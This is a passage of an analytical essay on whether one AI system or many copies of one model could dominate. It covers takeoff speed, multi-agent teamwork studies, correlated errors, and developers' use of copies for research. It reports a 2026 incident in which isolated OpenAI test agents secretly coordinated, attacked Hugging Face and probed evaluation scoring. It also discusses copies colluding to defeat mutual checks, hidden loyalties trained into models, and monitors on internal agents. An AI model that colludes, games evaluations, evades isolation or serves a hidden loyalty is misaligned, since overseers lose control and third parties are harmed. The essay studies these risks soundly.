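Cheap training also creates a problem for the argument that one system would dominate. Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such an AI once they knew how, and he expects the key ideas to come from researchers who publish their work openly. He thinks one AI could still become dominant because it could use its power to gain more. The first AI to steal a large number of chips could use them to steal more or to sabotage its rivals.

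Christiano has suggested that weaker, well-behaved AIs could use up the opportunities a stronger AI would exploit, for example by securing computers and taking the profitable investments first. Byrnes replies that a much more capable AI would find opportunities its predecessors couldn't, so Christiano's approach would work only if progress came in a very large number of small steps.

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader argued that progress would come in steps. The reader expected somebody to have a worse version of the new method before anyone has a finished one, and thought developers would probably combine it with language models. The method would first work on a huge cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes thinks the early versions won't do anything impressive, because the method needs nearly all its parts.

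Another reader argued that since evolution works by small changes, each part of the brain's method must have been useful when it appeared. A third countered that people copying a finished steam engine part by part might have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

The first critic estimated that an AI like DeepMind's AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from skilled human play at Go to play far beyond any human's. If a skilled AI fits on one gaming card, 300 cards would be easy to find, but if it fills a large data centre, hardly anyone could increase its computing 300-fold. The amount of computing the first working version needs is therefore central to the dispute.

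Events since 2025 have made Byrnes's view of language models harder to defend but have not refuted it. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, but nobody has shown an AI building a large company alone. In July 2026, Byrnes added that the long run of improvements to language models reflects their dependence on data and computing, and is little evidence about a brain-like method. His claim remains untested because no such method has yet appeared.

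In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a scenario in which one AI runs as many copies. This is closer to current technology than the basement version, since a large developer already runs enormous numbers of sessions from one set of parameters. The dominant system wouldn't have to be one giant mind, but its copies would have to coordinate and overpower rival companies' models as well as people.

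### General ability from many limited agents

AGI might also appear without anyone building a general model, a possibility that *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls "patchwork AGI". Tomašev and his colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, build on Drexler's model but are more worried about what a large network of services might do collectively.

A group of AI agents could, for example, produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent organizes the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse them. A larger network could combine enough skills to do almost any intellectual work, with its agents finding and hiring each other through shared communication standards. It might also pay people for narrow jobs or physical work while setting the goals itself.

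The economic reason to expect general capability to come from a network of models is that the best general model costs too much for most tasks. Companies choose cheaper models that are good enough and use software to send each task to a suitable one. Tomašev and colleagues warn that nobody may notice when the network as a whole becomes generally capable. They suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems, across many kinds of work, that no member can solve alone. The change could be gradual, or come suddenly with better software for dividing up tasks.

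Part of their case has weakened since they made it. They said most models could handle software tasks of less than three hours, but METR has since measured a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for one model. A single model with the right tools can now do all four jobs in the financial example. As individual models become more general, the need to combine them to fill gaps in ability shrinks.

The argument from cost has held up better, because cheap models keep reaching levels that only expensive ones could reach a year or two earlier. Splitting up work can also improve its quality, as the use of critic agents did in the Remote Labor Index. But a customer can get both benefits by running several copies of one company's models. If most agents come from a few foundation models, as Barnett expects, a patchwork of agents may look more decentralized than it is.

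### How quickly a lead would have to grow

For one system to dominate, an ordinary lead has to turn into an overwhelming one before rivals catch up. If a follower is always L months behind and ability doubles every d months, then

leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = 2^(L/d)

If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times. The same six-month lead can therefore be harmless at one rate of progress and decisive at another.

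Even a 64-fold lead might not be enough to control the world. Suppose two developers can each supply 7 million AI workers, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025. One developer's supply then doubles every month for six months while the other's stays the same. The leader would have about 450 million workers, equal to an eighth of the human workforce. They could be extremely dangerous, particularly if they were better than people at hacking or designing weapons, but they would still depend on power stations and chip factories that other people run.

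The most important premise is that the leader can keep improving with what it already has, and that its rivals can't copy the improvements in time. Language models haven't met this condition. Large advances have required more chips, long training runs and money from investors or customers, and competitors have usually caught up within about a year. The condition could still hold if Byrnes's method exists and its inventors keep it secret. It could also hold if AI researchers inside one company found better algorithms for its existing chips much faster than other companies could.

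The Remote Labor Index provides a small test of Yudkowsky's fourth step, that the gains stay inside one project. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as the best model from any other developer, although its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored slightly below that model. If other developers pass 41% within a year, the lead will have been ordinary. If Anthropic's lead keeps growing through 2027 without a similar lead in chips, the fourth step will look much more plausible.

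## Judging whether many copies act as one

Whichever developer leads will run a very large number of copies of its best model at once. Those copies can be both millions of workers and one system, much as a bank with a thousand branches is one company to its shareholders and a thousand workplaces to its staff. Which description is more useful depends on how the copies are connected.

### Four tests

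Copies can be united in some ways and separate in others, so it helps to ask four questions about them:

1. Do they share parameters? If so, they have the same basic skills and the same blind spots.
2. Do they share memory? If so, each can use what another has just found out.
3. Do they pursue a common aim? Good evidence would be a copy that gives up its own task to help with another copy's.
4. Do they answer to one controller, who can redirect or stop them all?

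| Arrangement | Parameters | Memory | Aim | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's separate API calls | Shared, if all go to one model | Separate | Each has its own task | The customer, within the provider's limits |
| A team of agents inside one firm | Often shared | Partly shared, through messages and files | One project | The firm, within the provider's limits |
| A provider's whole fleet | Shared within each model and version | Separate for each customer | Many, often conflicting | The provider, though customers direct the work |

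A firm that sends 1,000 sets of accounts to 1,000 sessions gets something close to 1,000 temporary workers who never meet. If it lets the sessions write to a common file and puts one in charge, it has something closer to a department. The provider can switch off its whole fleet, so the fleet is one system in terms of control, even though the copies act as millions of workers.

The entries for aim are the least certain. Customers give the copies different instructions, but whatever they ask for, every copy has the same general tendencies from training, such as how hard it persists at a task.

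### Sending one improvement to every copy

A developer can train a model once and copy the new parameters to every server. Suppose a million copies each meet one hard case a week and send back five kilobytes of notes on it. Each week's notes would total only five gigabytes but cover a million cases. An accountant who met one hard case a week would need about 19,000 years to see that many. The developer then trains a central version on the notes and sends the result to all the copies.

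A developer can combine what a million copies learn on a million jobs by pooling their notes and training one version on everything. Developers already do something similar in ordinary training, when they divide the work among thousands of chips and combine the chips' adjustments. If the developer instead trained each copy separately on its own job, it might not be able to merge them into one model that did every job well, because training a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

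Pooling what copies learn works best for general skills. Most of what a copy knows about a particular client is useless to copies that work elsewhere, and the client may not allow the provider to train on it. An update can therefore make every copy a better accountant without giving any of them another copy's memory.

Specialised versions also weaken the link between copies. A small model that only translates has different parameters from the large model it came from, so an update made for the large one can't be applied to it directly. The developer can make a new small model from the improved large one, but that takes time and computing power, and some customers will keep the old version because they have already tested it.

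### A firm run by copies of one manager

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a version of Google that passes all four tests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't follow the work of 200,000 employees and has to rely on filtered reports. Copies of an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and handle every negotiation. A central copy, "mega-Sundar", would keep sending out specialised versions and absorbing what they learned. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for this copy alone, since one good strategic decision might be worth billions.

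Patel also expects such a firm to avoid the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue their own interests instead of their employer's. The firm could also copy a successful team, or the whole company, and send the copy into a new industry. Patel cites the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argues that the best companies don't take over every market because they consist of people and can't copy themselves.

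Even so, Patel doesn't think one company would necessarily absorb the economy. Firms should grow if copies make internal coordination easier, but a firm still needs profits and losses as an outside check on its plans. A company with no competitors could follow a bad plan for years. He also notes that the principal-agent problem would get worse at the top, because AI managers would know everything about the business but shareholders would know no more than they do now. He gives only a 25% chance that his picture is roughly right.

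Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a looser kind of unity, a collective superintelligence, in which a large number of smaller intellects together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. Its members need not share parameters, and human firms and scientific communities are much weaker examples of the same thing. Bostrom expected a collective to do best on problems that divide into parts its members can solve separately. He also thought it could eventually become a single mind if its members were connected closely enough.

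### When a team of agents beats one

Researchers have begun to measure how much copies gain by working together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation. Both had the same tools and matched computing budgets. In some teams, the agents worked separately and pooled their results. Other teams had a coordinator, discussion among the agents, or both. The table gives average success rates on five of the six sets of tasks.

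| Work | One agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% |

The financial tasks were easy to divide. One agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to do these one after another and covered less. In Minecraft, one agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three steps. Teams gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although both were easy to see, and spent much of their budget on messages. The worst-performing kind of team succeeded only 17% of the time.

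Across all the tasks and kinds of team, using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3%, and the average would have been clearly negative without the gain in finance. Extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is a rough guide, because the study used models from 2025 and, on two of the six task sets, only 20 tasks for each combination. Teams also needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens for the same performance. At the higher figure, hardware that could supply 7 million workers on separate jobs would supply only about 1.1 million in teams.

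Later studies have also found little advantage for teams. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) used questions that require several linked facts. With the same number of reasoning tokens, one agent did as well as a team or better. They explain this with the data processing inequality from information theory: a message can't contain more information about the original question than its sender had, so each handover can lose information but can't add any. Teams become competitive when one agent makes poor use of a long record, because dividing the material helps with that problem.

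In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times as much computing power only tied with one agent on 134 simulated household tasks, at 73.9% each. *PACE* (2026) pooled hundreds of comparisons from many experiments. Teams won 37% of the comparisons with a single attempt by one agent, but only 24% of those with repeated attempts. Much of the apparent benefit of teamwork may therefore come from making more attempts. One study supplied half of the single-attempt comparisons, but even without that study, teams were not ahead on average in the repeated-attempt comparisons.

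Communication could increase steeply as groups grow. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. If every pair exchanged one message of 1,000 tokens, the larger group would use about 500 million tokens before doing any work. A hierarchy needs far fewer messages, but its managers have to summarise what they pass on. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. Larger teams used more tokens, both per agent and in total.

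Patel answers that future copies will exchange their internal representations directly, with almost no miscommunication, whereas the agents in these experiments had to write to each other in text. But Patel also suggests that copies may do better to keep exchanging discrete tokens, though not necessarily words of a human language, because compressing a thought forces an agent to work out what matters. Teams can also finish some jobs sooner, an advantage that accuracy tests don't measure. Each copy can write only so fast, so a firm with an urgent job that divides well may pay much more to split it among several copies.

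### How often models make the same mistake

AI models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
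| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models regardless of developer. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, because when the official answer is wrong, good models that give the right one count as making the same mistake. Faulty keys can't easily explain all of the agreement, but they could exaggerate how similar the best models are.

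An older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. On one of them, all 37 gave the same wrong answer out of nine. Copies of one model should be more alike than any two of these models. But models generate text partly at random, so two copies can still answer differently.

Shared errors limit what a customer gains by asking more copies. Suppose n copies estimate the same quantity, each as accurately as one person, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is r. Averaging their answers is then only as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

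independent estimates = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between copies, r, is 0.1, ten copies are worth about five independent people, a thousand are worth 9.9, and a million are worth ten. Even if r is only 0.01, a million copies are worth 100 people. The leaderboard percentages don't give r directly, but with any lasting correlation, adding copies eventually brings almost no further benefit.

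Copies that do different jobs still add to total output, but they can also all fail at once. Suppose a million people each prepare one set of accounts a year, and each has a 1% chance of making a serious error. If their errors are independent, about 10,000 sets will be faulty every year. If a million copies do the work instead and share a weakness that has a 1% chance of affecting all their accounts in a given year, none will be faulty in most years and a million will be faulty in a bad one. The average is the same, but an insurer or a bank regulator would much prefer the steady number of errors from people.

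Shared errors also make it harder for copies to check each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues used some models to judge others and found that the judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. In a simulation of hiring, 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly selected AI model, about 20% got no interview. Every firm was filling the same job, and some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for it, so not all of this agreement was error.

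People make correlated mistakes too, since they read the same textbooks and follow the same fashions. Copies are easier to correct because a developer who finds a fault can fix it in all of them with one update, though that update can also introduce a new fault in all of them.

### Whether copies would collude

Drexler's model of AI services has many separate systems that compete and check each other, and he argued that collusion between them would be fragile. To deceive people together, the systems would have to find each other, agree on a plan and keep it secret, and any one of them could ruin the plan by reporting it. People can make collusion harder by using systems with different training and information, preventing them from communicating, and rewarding any that expose the others.

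If 700 systems each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a plan, the chance that none did would be less than one in a thousand. But copies of one model aren't independent. If they all responded to the plan in the same way, there would be a 99% chance that none of them reported it. Drexler's argument therefore depends on variety among the systems, which a fleet built on one model lacks.

In July 2026, AI agents coordinated during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills, although OpenAI meant each one to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model. Greenblatt (2026), in a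 short summary with the same title, attributes about 5% of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

About 500 of the agents didn't join the attack, but most of them probably weren't active on the message board at the time, so this is weak evidence of restraint. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started and found that over 90% quickly took part, so at most about 50 of them stayed out. METR describes one agent that refused outright because it judged the activity malicious.

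The agents also divided up the work. METR estimates that one of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed its orders on. Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster who used the idea of a "virtual human", was one of the investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she was struck by how far the agents went to help each other. She reports that some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and that they didn't leave the work to others. This kind of behaviour counts as evidence in the test for a common aim.

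Most of the participants also expected to benefit. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants, but didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. In 97 cases, the reasoning included learning how the evaluation would be scored, and in 21 it included helping other agents. A reader of Cotra's post suggested that each agent was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication useful. This is a simpler explanation than group loyalty, though both could be true.

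The incident is strong evidence that copies meant to be isolated don't always stay separate, and that copies can organise themselves within days. It is much weaker evidence about a provider's whole fleet. These agents had similar tasks, a shared obstacle and a way to reach each other, whereas copies working for rival companies have conflicting instructions and normally no common channel. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board. The group that formed was far from a single mind, since its members sometimes came into conflict and didn't find the general way around the scoring they were looking for.

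By the four tests, the agents on 8 July mostly shared parameters and had one controller, OpenAI, but were supposed to have separate memories and tasks. Three days later, hundreds of them shared a store of information and a joint project that OpenAI hadn't ordered. OpenAI could still shut them down, but it was no longer directing what they did.

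## Judging who would hold the copies and what they would do with them

Every copy takes up chips, so the developer must choose between renting it to a customer and putting it to work on the next model. A developer that cared only about profit would keep copies for its own research until another would be worth no more there than a customer would pay for it. For example, if customers pay $40 an hour, the developer would keep the first thousand copies if each is worth $500 an hour to its research, but rent out the hundred-thousandth if that one would be worth only $5.

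The choice depends on how fast extra research copies lose their value and how much the developer would gain from having the next model sooner.

### The case for keeping them

Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its best models for AI research. According to Knowt's study notes on the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a programming model, Agent-3, at 30 times human speed in March 2027, and by September it has 300,000 copies of the next model, Agent-4, running at 50 times human speed.

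Multiplying copies by speed gives the equivalent of 6 million people working day and night in March and 15 million in September, or 18 million and 45 million people working eight-hour days. Epoch AI's central estimate for everything OpenAI served to customers in 2025 was 7 million, so OpenBrain devotes several times that much labour to its own research.

It does so because its rivals are three to nine months behind, according to a footnote in *AI 2027*, close enough to overtake a leader that spends its chips on customers. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that companies probably wouldn't release many new models while AI was rapidly improving AI, because they would rather use the resources to go faster.

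In this scenario, OpenBrain still lets customers hire plenty of cheap AI workers, but never its best ones. In July 2027, four months after Agent-3 began working inside the company, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much.

### The case for selling them

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the opposite case in March 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Output per hour of work in the United States grew about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute about 0.2 percentage points of that to private research and development, and about 0.4 points, or roughly a fifth of the growth, to private and publicly funded research combined. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning on the job.

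The American economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a company that could automate both would find most of its customers outside research. And a company that does research usually keeps only a small part of the benefit, because others learn from its results.

Their last argument is that research is hard to automate. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others involved handling samples, running equipment or directing long studies. An AI that could do all 14 could probably do most other jobs too, so they expect AI to spread through the wider economy before it takes over research.

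This is a good argument about where most of the value lies, but a weaker one about what a developer will do with its first capable copies. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so AI researchers lack the physical tasks that protect medical scientists from automation. A developer also keeps more of the benefit of its research than most firms do, since a better model wins customers straight away. It could agree with Erdil and Barnett about the size of the market and still keep its copies for its own research for a year to have better ones to sell.

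Anthropic seems to see its own position this way. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build the next AI. On his reading, the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

### When extra researchers have to wait for chips

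More research copies are useful only if there are enough chips to test their ideas. Suppose one test takes 1,000 chips for a week and a laboratory has 100,000 chips for experiments. It can run 100 tests a week, so 100 copies with one idea a week each would use all the chips. At the same rate, 10,000 copies would produce ideas 100 times faster than the laboratory could test them.

The extra researchers could still help by choosing more carefully which ideas to test, or by designing tests that need fewer chips. If they cut the chips per test to a tenth, the laboratory could run 1,000 tests a week. But the copies also need chips to run on, and the developer has to take those from experiments or customers.

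Erdil and Barnett think experiments matter a great deal. AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest improvement in software of the fields they compared, at three to four times a year for each. They concede that this doesn't show how far researchers can make up for a lack of experiments, and they know of no good estimate. For comparison they use the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which is about 0.7. With x as research labour, y as experiments and equal weight on both, that gives

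progress = ((x^−0.43 + y^−0.43) ÷ 2)^(−2.33)

The table holds experiments at 1 and adds researchers.

| Research labour | Speed of progress |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 |

On these assumptions, the first few multiples of research labour are worth a lot and further multiples add very little, so a developer would soon do better to rent out additional copies. The limit of five depends on the borrowed elasticity and would disappear if the true elasticity were 1 or more.

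In *AI 2027*, a company's 200,000 fast copies make overall progress only about four times as fast, because the same shortage of computing power holds them back. At that speed, two years of progress at the earlier pace would take six months, which could be enough to settle a race between companies a few months apart. Research can therefore still be a good use for copies even if scarce chips prevent an explosion.

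### What the figures from inside Anthropic show

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reported. Anthropic produced all these figures itself, partly from staff messages and other internal records.

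Thirty thousand agents is far fewer than the 200,000 copies in *AI 2027*, and their output would be small next to what a large provider sells. At 50 tokens a second each, they would write about 130 billion tokens a day, less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's daily output for customers in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI are different companies, and Anthropic has other internal platforms, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most copies at a leading developer still work for customers.

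A small number of copies can still have a large effect on research. METR staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The speed-up mentioned earlier means that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason.

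The 1.9 figure includes every cause, so AI's own contribution is smaller. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so on that guess AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The estimate also varies with the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's older models scored too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

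Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that in September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its published account of the model's abilities and risks. These measurements can't show whether Anthropic has reached its threshold, because the differences that matter are now smaller than the error in any of them.

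Employees report much bigger gains for themselves. Those who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such answers are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk assessment for relying on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and framing problems. By the formula above, even a true 12-fold gain would make progress only 2.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress takes 5.4 times the labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a doubling would take a gain of about five times, if the gain takes the form of faster work. Anthropic's own estimate was that a doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed then, or about 40-fold if that gain was fourfold.

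METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress, which counts against Erdil and Barnett's expectation that research would soon run into a shortage of experiments. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had already become the constraint.

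### Why developers still need customers

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about $17 billion of it in the third quarter, according to share prospectus figures reported in ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). Interim results are usually unaudited, but a company can be sued for misstating them. Renting out copies was already Anthropic's main business in 2025, when Amodei told Big Technology for *The Making Of Dario Amodei* that most of the company's revenue came through its API or from other firms that built Claude into their products.

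More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American firms by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Such a firm may be running a department of agents or paying for a few hundred subscriptions, so the count indicates how widely Claude is used, but not how much work it does.

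Anthropic's bills make it hard to give up this income. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* puts its contractual obligations at $895 billion, mostly for computing. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that about half falls due by the end of 2030, which is more than $100 billion a year. A developer that kept all its copies for research would need investors to pay these bills until the research produced something to sell.

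OpenBrain's strategy is thus affordable only for a developer with very patient investors, government backing or a large income from something else. Developers are more likely to rent out most copies and put the best ones to work on research first. They also have a reason to delay selling their best models, because rivals can't train on a model's answers while it stays internal. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, and Mint thinks these probably include other developers that train their models on Claude's answers.

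### How widely others can get the copies

Few companies can pay to develop a leading model, as Barnett argued in 2023, and those few depend on an even smaller number of data centre owners. Anthropic, for example, rents computing power from Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, among others, and Alphabet's Google sells models that compete with Anthropic's Claude. A supplier in this position could favour its own models when chips are short.

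Competition has so far kept any seller from getting far ahead of the others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March, Anthropic led with 1,503 points. OpenAI was fourth with 1,481, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, was sixth with 1,424. On this scale, Anthropic's 79-point lead over DeepSeek means people would prefer its answer 61% of the time. But the differences may be larger on long jobs, such as the freelance projects on which Fable 5.2 leads, than these votes on short answers suggest.

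Nobody can take back an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Epoch AI estimated that such models were about four months behind the leading ones in 2026. Stanford HAI found that the gap in scores grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026.

These comparisons cover only models that the public can use. METR saw three Anthropic models, trained between July and October, that were better than anything on public sale. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, may be one of them. If developers use a model for four months before releasing it, and open-weight models match it four months after its release, outsiders are eight months behind the developer. At twice the old pace, developers make as much progress in those eight months as they used to make in 16.

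Some of the strongest abilities went only to selected users even after launch. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to a restricted group first. Anthropic had earlier given Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations. The companies had good reasons for these limits, since a model that can break into computers is dangerous in the wrong hands. But the limits also let a few companies decide who has the most capable copies, so the rented-worker argument fails for the abilities that matter most in a conflict.

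### How loyal copies could concentrate power

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. A minister who wants to freeze his opponents' bank accounts needs officials to draw up the list, bank staff to freeze the accounts and police to deal with the protests. Any of them can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If copies of an AI replace the officials and bank staff, and obey whoever holds the minister's login, the police are the only people left who can refuse.

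Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). None of the copies has to be cleverer than a competent official. Their number and obedience are enough, because they remove the need to persuade anyone. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways it could happen:

- A leader replaces officials or soldiers with AI that is openly loyal to him.
- Someone who helps to train a model secretly teaches it to serve them, and every copy inherits the loyalty, including those that customers rent.
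- A small group has sole use of AI that is unusually good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The second route gives the strongest reason to doubt that AI rented out as many separate workers would be safe. A million copies could work for a million different customers and do every job well while sharing a hidden loyalty, in which case selling them widely would spread the danger.

Companies have some protections. Anthropic runs every action of its internal agents through an automated monitor, which blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them. These checks target misbehaving agents, and the people who run them answer to the company. Developers can also train a model to refuse unlawful orders. Every copy would then refuse, whereas some members of a human staff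 might obey. But whoever controls the training could remove the refusal from every copy at once.

Few people may hold that control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a single share, and four of them can decide any ordinary question. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, can appoint a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz points out that founders and employees together can overrule it. Nothing in this suggests that the founders intend harm, and the trust is a stronger check than most companies have, but a small group would still make decisions about a very large workforce.

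Competition is the best reason to doubt that loyal copies would lead to one-party control. If the opposition, the courts and the newspapers can hire copies as good as the minister's, they can search the same records, draft legal challenges and look for hidden loyalties in the government's AI. A thousand loyal analysts give him little advantage over opponents who have as many. Rival governments and companies would also have strong reasons to expose a plot.

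This reply works better for analysis and persuasion than for force. Copies can't stop police drones for a newspaper or give a court its own army. The reply also assumes that the opponents' copies are as good, which is already doubtful because developers keep some models internal and restrict access to others. For now, a more basic protection is that copies still need people to direct and check their work, and no government or company could carry out a large plan without the consent of a great many of those people.
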